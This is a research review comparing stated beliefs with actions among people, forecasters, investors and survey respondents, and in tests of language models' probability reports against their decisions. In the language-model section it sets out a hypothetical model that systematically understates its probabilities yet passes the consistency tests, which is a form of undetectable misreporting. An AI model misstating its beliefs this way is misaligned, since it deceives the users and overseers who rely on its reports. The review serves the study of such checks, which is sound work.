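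Rutström and Wilcox also question whether people can observe the beliefs that guide their actions. A player may be aware only of an inclination to go up, and may have to infer her belief from it. Her report would then be an honest estimate that could be wrong. In their data, beliefs the researchers inferred from the partner's past moves could predict actions better than stated beliefs did, the opposite of Nyarko and Schotter's result.

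### A baseline for innocent divergence

The subjects in these games had little to gain by lying about their beliefs. They reported to the experimenter, so a false report could not trick an opponent into a bad move, as a message sent during play might, and the payment for a report depended on its accuracy. The main remaining motive for misreporting was to hedge between the report and the action, which the experimenters tried to limit. Alempaki and colleagues paid for only one task, and Wolff and Folli paid for the action in one round and the belief in another. Rey-Biel's early version used a weaker safeguard, paying at most £2 for the belief compared with £11 for the action.

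Their mismatch rates are therefore a rough baseline for how often people act against their stated beliefs without meaning to mislead anyone. The rate was about 25% in Nyarko and Schotter's repeated game, about a third in Rey-Biel's published study and in Wolff and Folli's, and nearly half in the other two. It would not be unusual, then, for someone's actions to conflict with their stated beliefs in 30% of similar decisions.

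But the baseline applies only to similar decisions. Most of the subjects were students, and they were predicting other people's choices in unfamiliar games. Deciding whether to accept a single bet on rain requires only one comparison with a threshold, so the rate of innocent mismatches may be lower. People commonly contradict a report to save effort when the better choice would earn them only an extra cent. Mismatches that give up most of the available payoff are rarer and need more explanation.

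Other kinds of agent may have very different baselines. An insurer that calculates expected payoffs with a fixed formula should almost never contradict its own probabilities, so a mismatch rate of 10% would be surprising. A language model can give different probabilities when it reasons about the same case again, but an observer can't infer how much a given model's answers vary from how much people's do. The observer would need to measure the agent's own mismatch rate on the same decisions, at the same stakes, when it has nothing to gain from a false report. Asking for the same belief several times would also help, since an agent whose answers vary by 20 percentage points will often contradict itself near the probability at which the best choice changes.

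## Field evidence from forecasters, investors and survey respondents

Outside the laboratory, people can gain more from a false report than the subjects in those games did. A weather company wants an audience, an economist wants a reputation, and a party supporter may enjoy giving an answer that makes her side look good. But field researchers can't tell people the odds, and they rarely know exactly what a report is worth to the person making it.

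### Weather forecasts that overstate small chances of rain

Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked 169,163 forecasts from The Weather Channel's website against hourly records from nearby weather stations. The forecasts ran from November 2004 to January 2006, covered 42 US locations and were made up to nine days ahead.

The site overstated small chances of rain. It gave a 20% chance for the same day 4,930 times, and rain followed about 270 times (5.5%) instead of the expected 986. Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were close to right. On average, same-day forecasts were 8.6 percentage points too high in the warm half of the year and 2.9 points too high in the cool half. Someone who took precautions whenever the chance of rain was at least 10% would have acted on every 20% forecast, and would have done better on average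 to ignore them.

Bickel and Kim's method may account for some of this. They counted less than a hundredth of an inch of rain as none, and for same-day forecasts they counted only rain that fell after they had collected the forecast. The second choice does not affect next-day forecasts, but those were still 3.4 points too high on average. The site also published the highest hourly probability in a 12-hour window, which should have made its figures too low, because the chance of rain at some point in the window is at least that high.

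The Weather Channel's meteorologists may have overstated low chances of rain because viewers complain more about unexpected rain than about unexpected sunshine. Bickel and Kim suggest that the forecasting software could also explain it. The meteorologists adjusted probabilities indirectly, by changing the verbal forecast, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder". Software then made the smallest change to the underlying probabilities that would fit the new wording. The cutoff for a dry forecast was 29%, and the software seems to have treated all probabilities below it as nearly equivalent. A meteorologist who believed the chance of rain was 5% could therefore have published 20% without meaning to.

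The forecasts for seven to nine days ahead, which people rarely edited, had a different fault. Eight days ahead, the computer gave a 60% chance 4,082 times and a 50% chance only 95 times. Human editing seems to have made the shorter-range forecasts much better overall but added the bias at the low end. Either a wish to avoid complaints or a clumsy tool could have caused that bias during editing. The company also chose the tool, and may have been slow to fix errors that its audience didn't mind.

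Comparing providers with different incentives could help show whether those incentives affect forecasts. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) examined almost 13 million probability-of-precipitation forecasts from the National Weather Service, a government agency, and two companies, The Weather Channel and CustomWeather. The agency's three-day forecasts were about 6 percentage points too low on average. This fits the idea that a commercial audience pushes forecasts up, but the providers also use different models and tools.

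The editing tool did not collect the probability that the meteorologists had in mind, and nobody has measured what an unexpected shower costs the company. Changing the meteorologists' incentives, for example by paying them according to the Brier score for a year, would be more informative than checking their calibration further.

### Economic forecasters and their reputations

Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies*, model forecasters who care about their reputation, about beating their rivals or about pushing opinion in one direction. Concern for reputation can distort forecasts even if clients judge forecasters only against actual outcomes.

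Suppose the consensus forecast for economic growth is 2%, while a forecaster's own research points to 4%. She gives the two equal weight and believes growth will be about 3%. If she reports 3% and her clients assume she is honest, they will infer that her research pointed to 4% and later judge its quality by comparing that 4% with actual growth. Since she expects growth of 3%, she wants them to think her research pointed to 3%. She therefore reports 2.5%, as an honest forecaster would if her research had pointed to 3%.

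Clients who expect a forecaster to move her forecast toward the consensus will correct for it, which gives her a reason to move even closer. No precise report is stable, so in equilibrium she can convey only a rough message, such as "above the consensus", and her forecasts are vague but not biased. A prize for the best forecast instead pushes forecasters apart, as in the one-prize contests described earlier.

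Researchers can test these theories by counting how often growth exceeds forecasts that were above the consensus. If a forecaster reports the middle of her range of expectations, growth should exceed her forecast about half the time, whether the forecast is above or below the consensus. Suppose she believes growth will be 3% and the consensus is lower. If she reports 2.5% to stay near the crowd, growth will exceed her forecast more than half the time. If she reports 3.5% to stand out, growth will exceed it less than half the time.

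The count shows whether forecasts were too close to the consensus or too far from it, but not why. A forecaster who overrates her own research might give it a weight of 75% and sincerely believe 3.5%. One who underrates hers might give it 25% and sincerely believe 2.5%. Each would produce the same record as a strategic forecaster.

Laboratory experiments can remove this ambiguity by controlling what each forecaster knows. *Looking into Crystal Balls*, by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, found that people rewarded for seeming well informed were more likely to report truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain, as the standard theory predicts. Suppose a forecaster has a clue that is right 70% of the time. If both outcomes seemed equally likely beforehand, she should expect the one the clue indicates. If one outcome had a 90% chance beforehand and the clue indicates the other, the first still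 has a 79% chance, so she may hide the clue to avoid looking wrong. The experiment also found two kinds of behaviour that the theory does not predict.

Researchers using field data can't see forecasters' private research or how much a good reputation is worth to them. The most useful evidence would come from the same forecasters predicting the same quantity both under their own names and anonymously. Overconfidence should affect both forecasts equally, while concern for reputation should affect only the named one.

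### Investors whose holdings barely follow their forecasts

Surveys of investors let researchers compare reported beliefs with actions that involve large sums. For *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios*, Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2019) worked with the fund manager Vanguard. Every two months from February 2017 to June 2020, Vanguard emailed a survey to a sample of its US clients, receiving 46,419 responses. Clients stated the return they expected from the US stock market over the next year and gave probabilities for five ranges of returns. The researchers matched these answers to anonymised account records. Respondents had an average of $520,000 at Vanguard, 67.5% of it in shares. Only about 2.5% to 4% of clients responded when first contacted, and they were older and richer than those who did not.

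A risk-neutral investor would put everything into shares whenever they had a higher expected return than a safe asset. The usual benchmark, which the economist Robert Merton published in 1969, allows for risk aversion:

share of wealth in stocks = (expected return − safe return) / (γ × variance of returns),

where γ measures risk aversion. The historical standard deviation of stock returns is about 20% a year, so the variance is 0.04. With γ = 4, an investor who becomes one percentage point more optimistic should move another 1/(4 × 0.04) = 6.25% of her wealth into stocks. With γ = 6, the figure is about 4.2%.

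Among Vanguard's clients, an extra percentage point of expected stock returns was associated with only 0.69 percentage points more of the portfolio in stocks. For the formula to give a figure that small, γ, the investor's risk aversion, would have to be 36, while experiments usually find values between 3 and 10. With a γ of 36, the formula implies that an investor would put only about 4% of her portfolio in stocks if they earned six percentage points more than the safe asset.

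The mismatch is just as large if an observer infers beliefs from holdings. At γ = 4, someone with 67.5% in stocks should expect them to beat the safe asset by 10.8 percentage points. The average respondent expected a total return of only 4.64%.

Giglio and colleagues tested several explanations, including that survey answers are noisy measures of beliefs. Noise in the answers would not affect clients' holdings, so it would make the link between beliefs and holdings look weaker than it is. The survey measured the expected return both directly and through the five probabilities, and the correlation between the two measures was only 0.49. Using each to correct for noise in the other raised the estimate of the link from 0.69 to 1.18. The correction is incomplete if the same mistake affects both answers.

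The other explanations concern what happens between forming a belief and acting on it. Every row of the table except the first includes the correction for noise.

| Investors | Extra percentage points in stocks per extra point of expected return |
|---|---|
| All, before correcting for noise | 0.69 |
| All, after correcting for noise | 1.18 |
| Trade less than 0.5% of their portfolio a month | 0.74 |
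| Trade more than 4% a month | 1.76 |
| Log in less than once a month | 1.05 |
| Log in at least seven times a month | 1.64 |
| Not confident in their forecasts | 0.81 |
| Extremely confident | 1.45 |
| Trade often, log in often, are extremely confident and have a tax-advantaged account | 3.55 |

Taxes also affect the figure. Among clients with both kinds of account, it was 1.42 in tax-advantaged accounts and 1.20 in ordinary ones, where selling shares at a profit can bring a tax bill. The estimate in the last row of the table is close to the benchmark, but it is based on few people and its margin of error runs from roughly 1 to 6. These investors may therefore follow the formula closely or hardly differ from everyone else.

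Inertia seems to explain a good deal. A change in a client's beliefs did not predict when she would trade, but when she did trade, it helped predict whether she bought or sold shares and how much. A later review, *Investor Beliefs and Expectation Formation* (Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues, 2025), extends the survey to June 2025 and more than 109,000 responses. The estimates hardly changed, at 0.69 before the correction and 1.10 after it. The review also reports that in the stock market crash of early 2020, when the average client's expected return for the next year fell to 1%, the most optimistic third of investors reduced the share of stocks in their portfolios only from 68% to 64%.

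Professionals' beliefs and actions are also weakly linked. The review cites work by Dahlquist and Ibert, who found that institutional investors' US stock holdings were two to four percentage points higher for each extra percentage point of expected long-term return above the safe rate. They attribute the muted response to mandates that restrict what a fund may hold. A pension fund's holdings would then partly reflect its rules, which makes them an imperfect guide to its managers' beliefs.

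Little of this looks strategic, since the clients had no obvious reason to mislead Vanguard's researchers and nobody paid them for their answers. Their holdings are better evidence of how far sincere people can depart from a benchmark that leaves out taxes, habit and doubt. The benchmark may also be wrong for them, because the survey question covered only the next year and a client saving for retirement may care more about the next twenty. The economist John Cochrane, whom the 2025 review cites, warns that people may not use "expect" to mean a statistical average. A researcher would need to know an investor's attitude to risk, her tax position and how long she plans to invest to judge whether her holdings contradict her beliefs. No study has varied the reward for an honest forecast while also tracking the forecaster's portfolio.

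### Paying partisans for correct answers

In American surveys, supporters of the president's party tend to describe the economy as healthier than opponents do, even when the questions are factual. The two groups may believe different things, or some respondents may be giving answers they know or suspect are wrong because those answers make their party look good. Political scientists call the latter expressive responding.

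Paying survey respondents for correct answers can help distinguish sincere answers from insincere ones. Suppose a Republican thinks there is a 70% chance that unemployment rose under a Republican president and a 30% chance that it fell. In an ordinary survey, she loses nothing by saying it fell, and she may enjoy saying so. If a correct answer earns $2, "it rose" is worth $1.40 on average and "it fell" is worth 60 cents. She should then say it rose, unless defending her party is worth more than 80 cents to her. Someone who thinks unemployment probably fell has no reason to change her answer. So if the gap between the parties shrinks under payment, some of the unpaid answers were presumably insincere.

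Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, tested whether paying for correct answers reduces partisan bias. They used two nationally representative surveys, in 2004 and 2008, when George W. Bush was president. The surveys covered quantities such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the price of petrol, and some respondents were paid $1 or $2 for each correct answer. Bias was measured as the share of answers that erred in favour of the respondent's party minus the share that erred against it. Payment reduced this bias from 11.5 percentage points to 6.1.

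Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, found that paying respondents for correct answers reduced the gap between the parties' answers by slightly more than half. In a second experiment they also paid people for answering "don't know", and the gap shrank further. If a correct answer earns $1 and "don't know" earns 40 cents, a respondent who cares only about the money should answer "don't know" whenever her best answer has less than a 40% chance of being right. The further reduction therefore suggests that some partisan answers were guesses by people who were aware they didn't know the answer.

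Later studies have produced very different figures. In *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024) asked people to judge true and false messages they had not seen before, because they suspected that earlier experiments had relied too much on familiar facts. According to Linköping University's *Sincerely misled*, 66% to 78% of the partisan difference remained when participants could earn up to $1.50 per message.

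Before and after the 2024 presidential election, Rholes and Wabitsch (2026), in *When Talk Isn’t Cheap*, asked survey respondents to forecast inflation. Without payment for accuracy, Democrats' average forecast rose from 1.72% to 11.62% after the presidency changed hands, while Republicans' fell from 6.02% to −2.12%. Among respondents who could earn up to $10 for an accurate forecast, paid a year later, the gap between the parties was about 70% smaller. The table also includes a 2021 study by Peterson and Iyengar, as Rholes and Wabitsch describe it.

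| Study | Questions | Reduction in the partisan gap or bias under payment |
|---|---|---|
| Rholes and Wabitsch | Future inflation | About 70% |
| Bullock and colleagues | Political facts | Slightly more than half |
| Prior and colleagues | Economic facts | 47% |
| Peterson and Iyengar | Politicised facts, such as climate change and voter fraud | About a third |
| Stein and colleagues | Unfamiliar true and false messages | 22% to 34% |

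The studies measure the gap in different ways, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Still, the low figure for unfamiliar messages makes sense. People who have never seen a claim have no knowledge about it to hide, as they might about unemployment, and may sincerely judge it by whether it suits their side.

### What payment changes besides honesty

A smaller gap does not prove that the unpaid answers were lies. *Expressive Survey Responding* separates "cheerleading", in which people knowingly misstate their beliefs, from "congenial inference", in which an unsure person settles for the answer that suits her party after a brief and one-sided search of her memory. Payment would reduce both, but it would reduce the second by making her think harder and form a different belief. *Partisan Bias in Surveys* notes that people make up many survey answers on the spot, so there may be no settled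 belief to misreport. The same may be true of the subjects in laboratory games whose stated beliefs changed from one moment to the next.

In their 2008 survey, Prior and colleagues offered one group no money but told its members that the questions had right and wrong answers and that accuracy was "really important" to the researchers.

| Group in 2008 | Wrong in own party's favour | Correct | Wrong in the other direction |
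|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey | 38.3% | 33.2% | 28.4% |
| Appeal for accuracy | 34.9% | 33.5% | 31.6% |
| $2 per correct answer | 34.1% | 35.7% | 30.3% |

The appeal reduced bias about as much as the money did but hardly changed the share of correct answers. If respondents had been hiding facts they knew, the appeal should have produced more correct answers. Instead, they seem to have made fewer mistakes in their party's favour and more against it, perhaps because they were leaning away from their usual guess or trying to look impartial to a researcher who had just asked for accuracy. When Prior and colleagues combined both surveys, payment did raise the share of correct answers, from 32.3% to 36.5%, so some respondents may still have been hiding what they knew. Accuracy incentives also reduced bias mainly among people who knew a lot about politics. That could be because these people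 had more facts to hide or because they had more to draw on when they thought harder.

Payment can even lead an honest respondent to answer strategically. Suppose she thinks the government fakes its unemployment figures. In an ordinary survey, she gives the rate she believes. If a correct answer earns her $2, she gives the official rate because she knows the researcher will mark her answer against it. The gap between the parties' answers shrinks, although her belief hasn't changed.

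*Expressive Survey Responding* concludes that the evidence for insincere answers on divisive political questions is "limited and ambiguous". According to the paper, people often use factual claims interchangeably to justify a loyalty that hardly changes, so they can drop a claim when it becomes a disadvantage and still vote as before. Graham and Yair, in *Less Partisan but No More Competent*, also note that some studies of politically sensitive questions have found no expressive responding. Even the evidence from around the 2024 election conflicts. Rholes and Wabitsch attribute most of the disagreement about inflation to cheap talk, while Dolan (2025), in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, reports on a study suggesting that the parties' different views of the economy may be sincere.

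People's actions are another check on whether they believe what they report. Prior and colleagues cite research by Gerber and Huber, who found that consumer spending rises after an election in places with many supporters of the winner. People there seem to believe their optimistic forecasts enough to spend money on them. But the finding concerns expectations about the future, so it is weak evidence about whether someone who misstates last year's unemployment rate believes her answer.

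Unlike most studies of forecasters and investors, these experiments vary the incentive, but they don't independently measure belief or how much a respondent values an answer that flatters her party. Offering the same person several payments could help to estimate that value, since someone who answers only to support her party should change her answer once the payment is large enough, while a sincere believer should not. But larger payments would also make both of them think harder, so researchers would need to give the unpaid group the same time and encouragement to work out the answer.

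## Tests of whether language models' decisions fit their reported probabilities

Researchers can ask a language model, a program that produces text in reply to a prompt, for a probability in one conversation and for a decision about the same case in another that contains no trace of the first. Stating the probability therefore cannot change the decision, whereas stating a belief did change decisions in some of the laboratory games. A survey respondent who forecasts inflation and then chooses an investment also remembers the forecast while choosing. With a language model, researchers can also repeat both questions hundreds of times.

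It is hard to test whether a model's decisions fit its reported probabilities because nobody knows what the model's utility is, or whether it has one. Economists can usually assume that a student prefers $10 to $5, but a model that reads "you will earn 10 points" may not act as though points matter. Researchers can use tests that work for any utility, or write the payoffs into the prompt and check whether the model follows them. Four recent studies use these approaches, and their conclusions appear to conflict.

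### Tests that work for any utility

Yamin and colleagues assume only that the agent tends to choose actions with a higher expected value given its belief. It may also choose partly at random or lean towards a default action.

The sufficiency test checks whether the report contains all the information about the outcome that the agent used to decide. Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of heart disease for each of 200 patients. In separate conversations, it diagnoses disease in 80 of them and no disease in the other 120. If it believes 30% for all 200, a given diagnosis has the same expected value for every patient. Only chance, unrelated to who is ill, can then explain why the diagnoses differ, so the same share of patients should be ill in both groups. If 36 of the 80 are ill (45%) but only 24 of the 120 (20%), the decisions contain information about the disease that the reports leave out.

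The model can pass this test even if its reports are inaccurate. If half the patients in each group were ill, it would pass despite badly underestimating the risk.

The monotonicity test checks whether choices shift consistently as the report rises. For each action, take its payoff if the patient is ill minus its payoff if the patient is healthy. Average these differences over the actions, according to how often the agent chooses each one, and call the result D. An agent with belief p then values its pattern of choices at B + pD, where B covers everything that does not depend on the belief. At a higher belief p′, it has a pattern worth B′ + p′D′. The agent prefers its own pattern at each belief, so

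B + pD ≥ B′ + pD′, and B′ + p′D′ ≥ B + p′D.

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling B and B′ gives

(p′ − p) × (D′ − D) ≥ 0.

D therefore cannot fall as the belief rises. The researchers do not know the payoffs, so they search for any set of payoffs under which D never falls. A model with two possible diagnoses would fail if it diagnosed disease more often as its reports rose from 10% to 30%, and then less often as they rose to 50%. (A model that diagnosed disease less and less often as its reports rose would pass, because the test does not require sensible aims.)

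Yamin and colleagues proved that these two conditions are all that anyone can test from reports, actions and outcomes without knowing the utility. An agent that meets both behaves exactly like some roughly rational agent whose beliefs equal its reports. However, they note that the tests would not rule out deliberate misreporting. Suppose a model always reports half the probability it believes, such as 20% when it believes 40%. Anyone who knew this could recover the belief from the report, so the decisions add no further information, and higher reports still go with higher beliefs. To an observer who does not know the payoffs, the model looks like an honest agent with a lower decision threshold.

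### Results on four diagnostic tasks

They applied the tests to two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, one set to reason at length and the other very little, and to DeepSeek R1 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout. The models assessed patients for structural heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. Each task had 200 cases, and each case was repeated five times. For each case, a model reported a probability in one conversation and, in a separate conversation, diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred.

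All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test, even after the researchers adjusted the reports to make them better calibrated. To measure how much information was missing from the reports, the researchers predicted each patient's true condition from the report alone, and then from the report and the action together. The table shows how much adding the action reduced the squared error.

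| Model | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9% | 6.9% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4% | 6.3% | −0.1% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22.4% | −3.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 5.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6% | 11.1% | 5.0% | 30.1% | 15.2% |

The improvement was clearly above zero in only half of the 16 cases. For the stronger models, the missing information was mostly too small to be useful, except on heart disease, where even GPT-5 with high reasoning left out a noticeable amount.

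A model can fail the test without hiding anything. Suppose it assigns some patients a 26% probability of disease and others 34%, rounds both to 30% in its reports, and diagnoses disease above 33%. Its decisions then separate two groups that its reports do not. Similarly, if reports vary between conversations around a more stable belief, a decision that depends on that belief will add information. The test also assumes that the model's utility depends only on the action and the outcome. A model that diagnosed disease more readily in older patients, whatever their risk, would fail if older patients were more often ill.

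A model's decisions may also draw on more than it can express in one number. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions and let them decline to answer. They measured both the model's stated confidence and the probability it assigned to its chosen answer when generating text. Each measure helped predict when the model would decline, even after they accounted for the other. Both measures captured only part of a richer signal in the models' internal activity. When the researchers strengthened the confidence signal inside one model, Gemma 3 27B, it declined less often, so the signal seems to affect the decision.

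The monotonicity results were better. Nine of the 16 cases clearly met the stricter condition, with choices shifting in a consistent direction as the reported probabilities rose. Another six were compatible with the weaker condition that D never falls, and only Llama on the fever task clearly violated it. No model clearly met the stricter condition on diabetes.

Yamin and colleagues also asked for probabilities with a prompt saying that answers would be scored by squared error. This changed GPT-5's and DeepSeek's reports about as much as repeating the original question did, but it changed Llama's considerably more. Another test checked whether a model's probability for a patient equalled the average of the probabilities it gave after learning one more fact, weighted by how likely it thought each possible value of that fact was. All the models typically broke this rule by much more than a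 statistical model trained on the data did, and the models whose decisions best fitted their reports did not necessarily follow it more closely.

### One inferred belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder reduce the effect of noise in a model's reports by inferring its belief from many answers. They gave nine models 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three domains. One was the kidney disease screening described earlier. In another, models judged whether a player in Werewolf, a party game with hidden roles, was a werewolf. In the third, they predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. One prompt asked for a numerical probability, two asked the model to pick from a range of likelihoods, and 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision.

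The researchers assume that a single hidden number between 0 and 1, the belief, underlies all 16 answers to a case. Each decision prompt has a curve that gives the chance of a "yes" at every belief. The curve must rise with the belief, but the researchers estimate its steepness and the point where it crosses 50% from the data. They fit the curves on one set of cases. On new cases, they infer the belief from the three answers about likelihood and use it to predict the 13 decisions, then do the reverse.

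For the most capable models, these predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in answers. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. For the strongest models, the method also worked on subject areas and kinds of decision prompt that the researchers had not used to fit the curves.

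A single reported probability predicted nearly as well as all the other answers combined. For the best models, it gave over 90% of the predictive performance above chance. This fits Yamin and colleagues' finding that strong models' reports leave out something, but usually not much. Smolin and Wilder also checked whether decisions carried information about the true outcome beyond the inferred belief, and found little for capable models. That test was easier to pass because they had inferred the belief partly from those decisions.

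Predictable decisions can still be wrong ones. If a model accepted bets at 4:1 odds only when its belief was above 50%, its curve would cross the middle at 50% and the predictions would be excellent, although a risk-neutral agent should accept at 20%. Smolin and Wilder therefore compared each fitted threshold with the one the prompt implied. They wrote three matching prompts for each of four thresholds. For kidney disease at 20%, the prompts were:

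- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%.
- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a case is four times as costly as screening a healthy patient.
- Decide whether to accept a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.

Of the three models with plotted thresholds, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed thresholds under all three wordings. Weaker models responded differently to the three versions, and often needed a higher belief to accept the bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently. That could be risk aversion, which the word "bet" may bring out. Such a model can report a probability of 30%, decline a bet at 4:1 odds and still behave very predictably.

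### How much to bet against a market price

A yes-or-no bet needs only a threshold, but when the agent can choose the stake, the best amount depends on its utility. Suppose an agent has $100 and believes an event has probability p. The market sells tickets that pay $1 if the event happens, at a price of c dollars. Staking x dollars buys x/c tickets, so the expected profit is

x × (p/c − 1).

This is proportional to the stake, so a risk-neutral agent, whose utility is linear, should stake all $100 on "yes" if p is above c and all $100 on "no" if p is below c.

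An agent with logarithmic utility values each doubling of its wealth equally. It maximises

p × ln(100 − x + x/c) + (1 − p) × ln(100 − x).

Setting the slope to zero gives a best stake on "yes" of

x = 100 × (p − c)/(1 − c)

when p is above c. When p is below c, the best stake on "no" is 100 × (c − p)/c. This is the Kelly criterion, which J. L. Kelly published in 1956. As *KellyBench* (2026) explains, it also makes a gambler's money grow as fast as possible over many bets. The gambler Bill Benter used a reduced version because his own probabilities might be wrong.

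*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with bets on a fair coin before harder questions. When the market put heads at 25%, the expected profit from staking the full $100 on heads was $100, so a model told to maximise linear utility should have staked everything. Under logarithmic utility, the best stake was 100 × 0.25/0.75, or $33.33, which would leave the bettor with $200 after heads and $66.67 after tails.

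GPT-4o and two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 gave the exact answer every time. Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small and GPT-4o mini always backed the right side but sometimes staked the wrong amount. Only Gemma 2 9B backed the wrong side, in two of its four bets. The models got these results even though one worked example in their instructions was wrong. It gave a stake of $13.30 on "no" for a belief of 15% and a price of 25%, where the formula gives $40.

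### Bets that contradict reported probabilities

The researchers then used 366 questions from Metaculus, a website that pools people's forecasts. One question was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. The researchers measured each model's belief in two ways, by asking it to state a probability and by having it answer "true" or "false" and recording the probability it assigned to each answer. In a separate conversation, the model saw a market price and placed a bet.

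The models often bet against their own reports. They backed the side their report favoured at most 79% of the time, about as often as the most consistent people in the laboratory games described earlier. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the rate was often below 50%. Under logarithmic utility, most models' stakes were on average further from the best stake than a stake of zero would have been.

The distance between stakes can exaggerate a trivial disagreement. If the price is 45.4 cents, a model with linear utility should stake $100 on "yes" if it reports 46%, but $100 on "no" if it reports 45%. The expected profit on the "yes" bet is only $1.32. A small change in the estimate can therefore produce the largest possible gap between stakes with little effect on expected profit. The gap is much smaller with logarithmic utility, for which the best stakes are about $1.10 on "yes" and 90 cents on "no".

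Pal and colleagues also tested two kinds of decision that involve no market. In one, models answered 400 trivia questions and could use a search tool if they were unsure. The researchers told the models in the prompt that the tool's answers were reliably correct. In the other, a user challenged the model's answer, and the researchers recorded whether the model stuck to it. A consistent model should search more often when its confidence is low and stick to its answer more often when its confidence is high.

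The researchers divided each model's answers into ten groups by confidence and checked whether the rate of searching or sticking to an answer changed steadily from group to group. A score of +1 means perfect consistency, 0 no relationship, and −1 the reverse of what confidence would suggest. Most search scores were positive but well below 1, and some combinations of model and confidence measure scored close to zero. When users challenged answers, GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and GPT-4o mini 0.88 across four sets of questions, compared with 0.44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The score uses only the order of the ten rates, so a model that almost always sticks to its answers could score badly because of tiny differences between groups.

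Better-calibrated models were not reliably more consistent. Consistency had an average correlation of 0.17 with calibration and 0.51 with task performance, though both figures are rough because they come from only seven models. Instructions made some difference to how three smaller models handled challenges. Having them state their confidence at the end of each answer raised consistency by 0.19 when the researchers measured confidence by how often repeated answers agreed, but by only 0.01 when they used the probability the model gave to its answer.

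### Coding contracts that fit overconfident estimates

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, reached a much more favourable conclusion about models' decisions, but not about their estimates. They offered Llama, GPT and Claude models contracts to write short computer programs. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1, so a risk-neutral agent should accept a contract whenever it thinks success is more likely than failure. Each model went through 512 sequences of nine contracts and learned the result of each one it accepted. The researchers chose the tasks so that a model could solve half of them.

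Every model was overconfident, and its average estimate of success remained above 50% even after it saw its failures. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective with experience, which raised its profits. By the fifth contract, it was accepting about half the time. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its acceptance rate, and its average profit stayed near zero.

The decisions nevertheless fitted the estimates. For each model, the researchers looked for a threshold that separated the contracts it accepted from those it declined. They let the threshold vary with the model's profits so far, because someone with more money may be more willing to take a risk. These thresholds correctly classified nearly all the decisions. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models were approximately rational given their estimates and made poor decisions because the estimates were too high.

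They also used the thresholds to work out each model's utility. At the threshold p, accepting and declining are equally good, so

p × (value of gaining $1) = (1 − p) × (value lost by losing $1).

If a model with no profits accepts a bet to win or lose a dollar only when the probability of winning is above 70%, losing a dollar must lower its utility about 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) as much as gaining a dollar raises it. Repeating the calculation at each level of profit gives the whole utility function. In every case, the researchers found that utility increased with money and that the model was risk-averse.

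The increase in utility is weak evidence of rationality because the method guarantees it. As long as every threshold is between 0% and 100%, both sides of the equation have the same sign, so if the first dollar has a positive value, every other dollar must too. The evidence for risk aversion could also be explained by the prompt, which told the models to decline any contract on which they were not confident of success. A model following that instruction might raise its threshold above 50% even if it were not risk averse.

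This leaves the threshold fit as the main evidence, but a good fit was fairly easy to achieve. The researchers chose the thresholds after seeing the decisions, with a separate one for each level of profit. If a model accepted 90% of its contracts, a threshold low enough to predict acceptance every time would be right 90% of the time. The models also gave the estimate and then the decision in a single reply, so a model that had just written "likelihood of success: 85%" had that number in its context when it wrote "yes" or "no".

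### Why the findings conflict

The studies differ in several ways that could affect how well decisions seem to fit reports.

| Study | Models | Report and decision in the same reply? | New information about the event when deciding? | What counts as a fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yamin and colleagues | GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout | No | No | Actions add nothing to the report, and choices shift consistently |
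| Smolin and Wilder | Nine, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra | No | No | One inferred belief predicts the other answers |
| Pal and colleagues, market bets | Seven, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | Yes, a market price | The bet is close to the best one for the reported probability |
| Barkan and colleagues | Llama, GPT and Claude models | Yes | No | A fitted threshold separates acceptances from refusals |

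Part of the conflict probably comes from the age of the models. Pal and colleagues tested no model newer than Gemini 2.5. Smolin and Wilder found large differences between strong and weak models, and their best results come from newer models. But age can't explain the whole conflict, because Barkan and colleagues found a close fit in Claude Sonnet 3.5, which is about as old as GPT-4o. GPT-4o bet perfectly on the coin, so an inability to calculate the best bet doesn't fully explain why it contradicted its reports on the Metaculus questions.

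The tasks also differ in difficulty. Following an instruction to screen at 20% takes one comparison, while betting on a company's revenue requires an estimate, a comparison with the price and a calculation. But models' decisions can fit their reported probabilities poorly even on simple tasks. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that models kept answering nearly every question under penalties so severe that, given their stated doubts, they should have declined.

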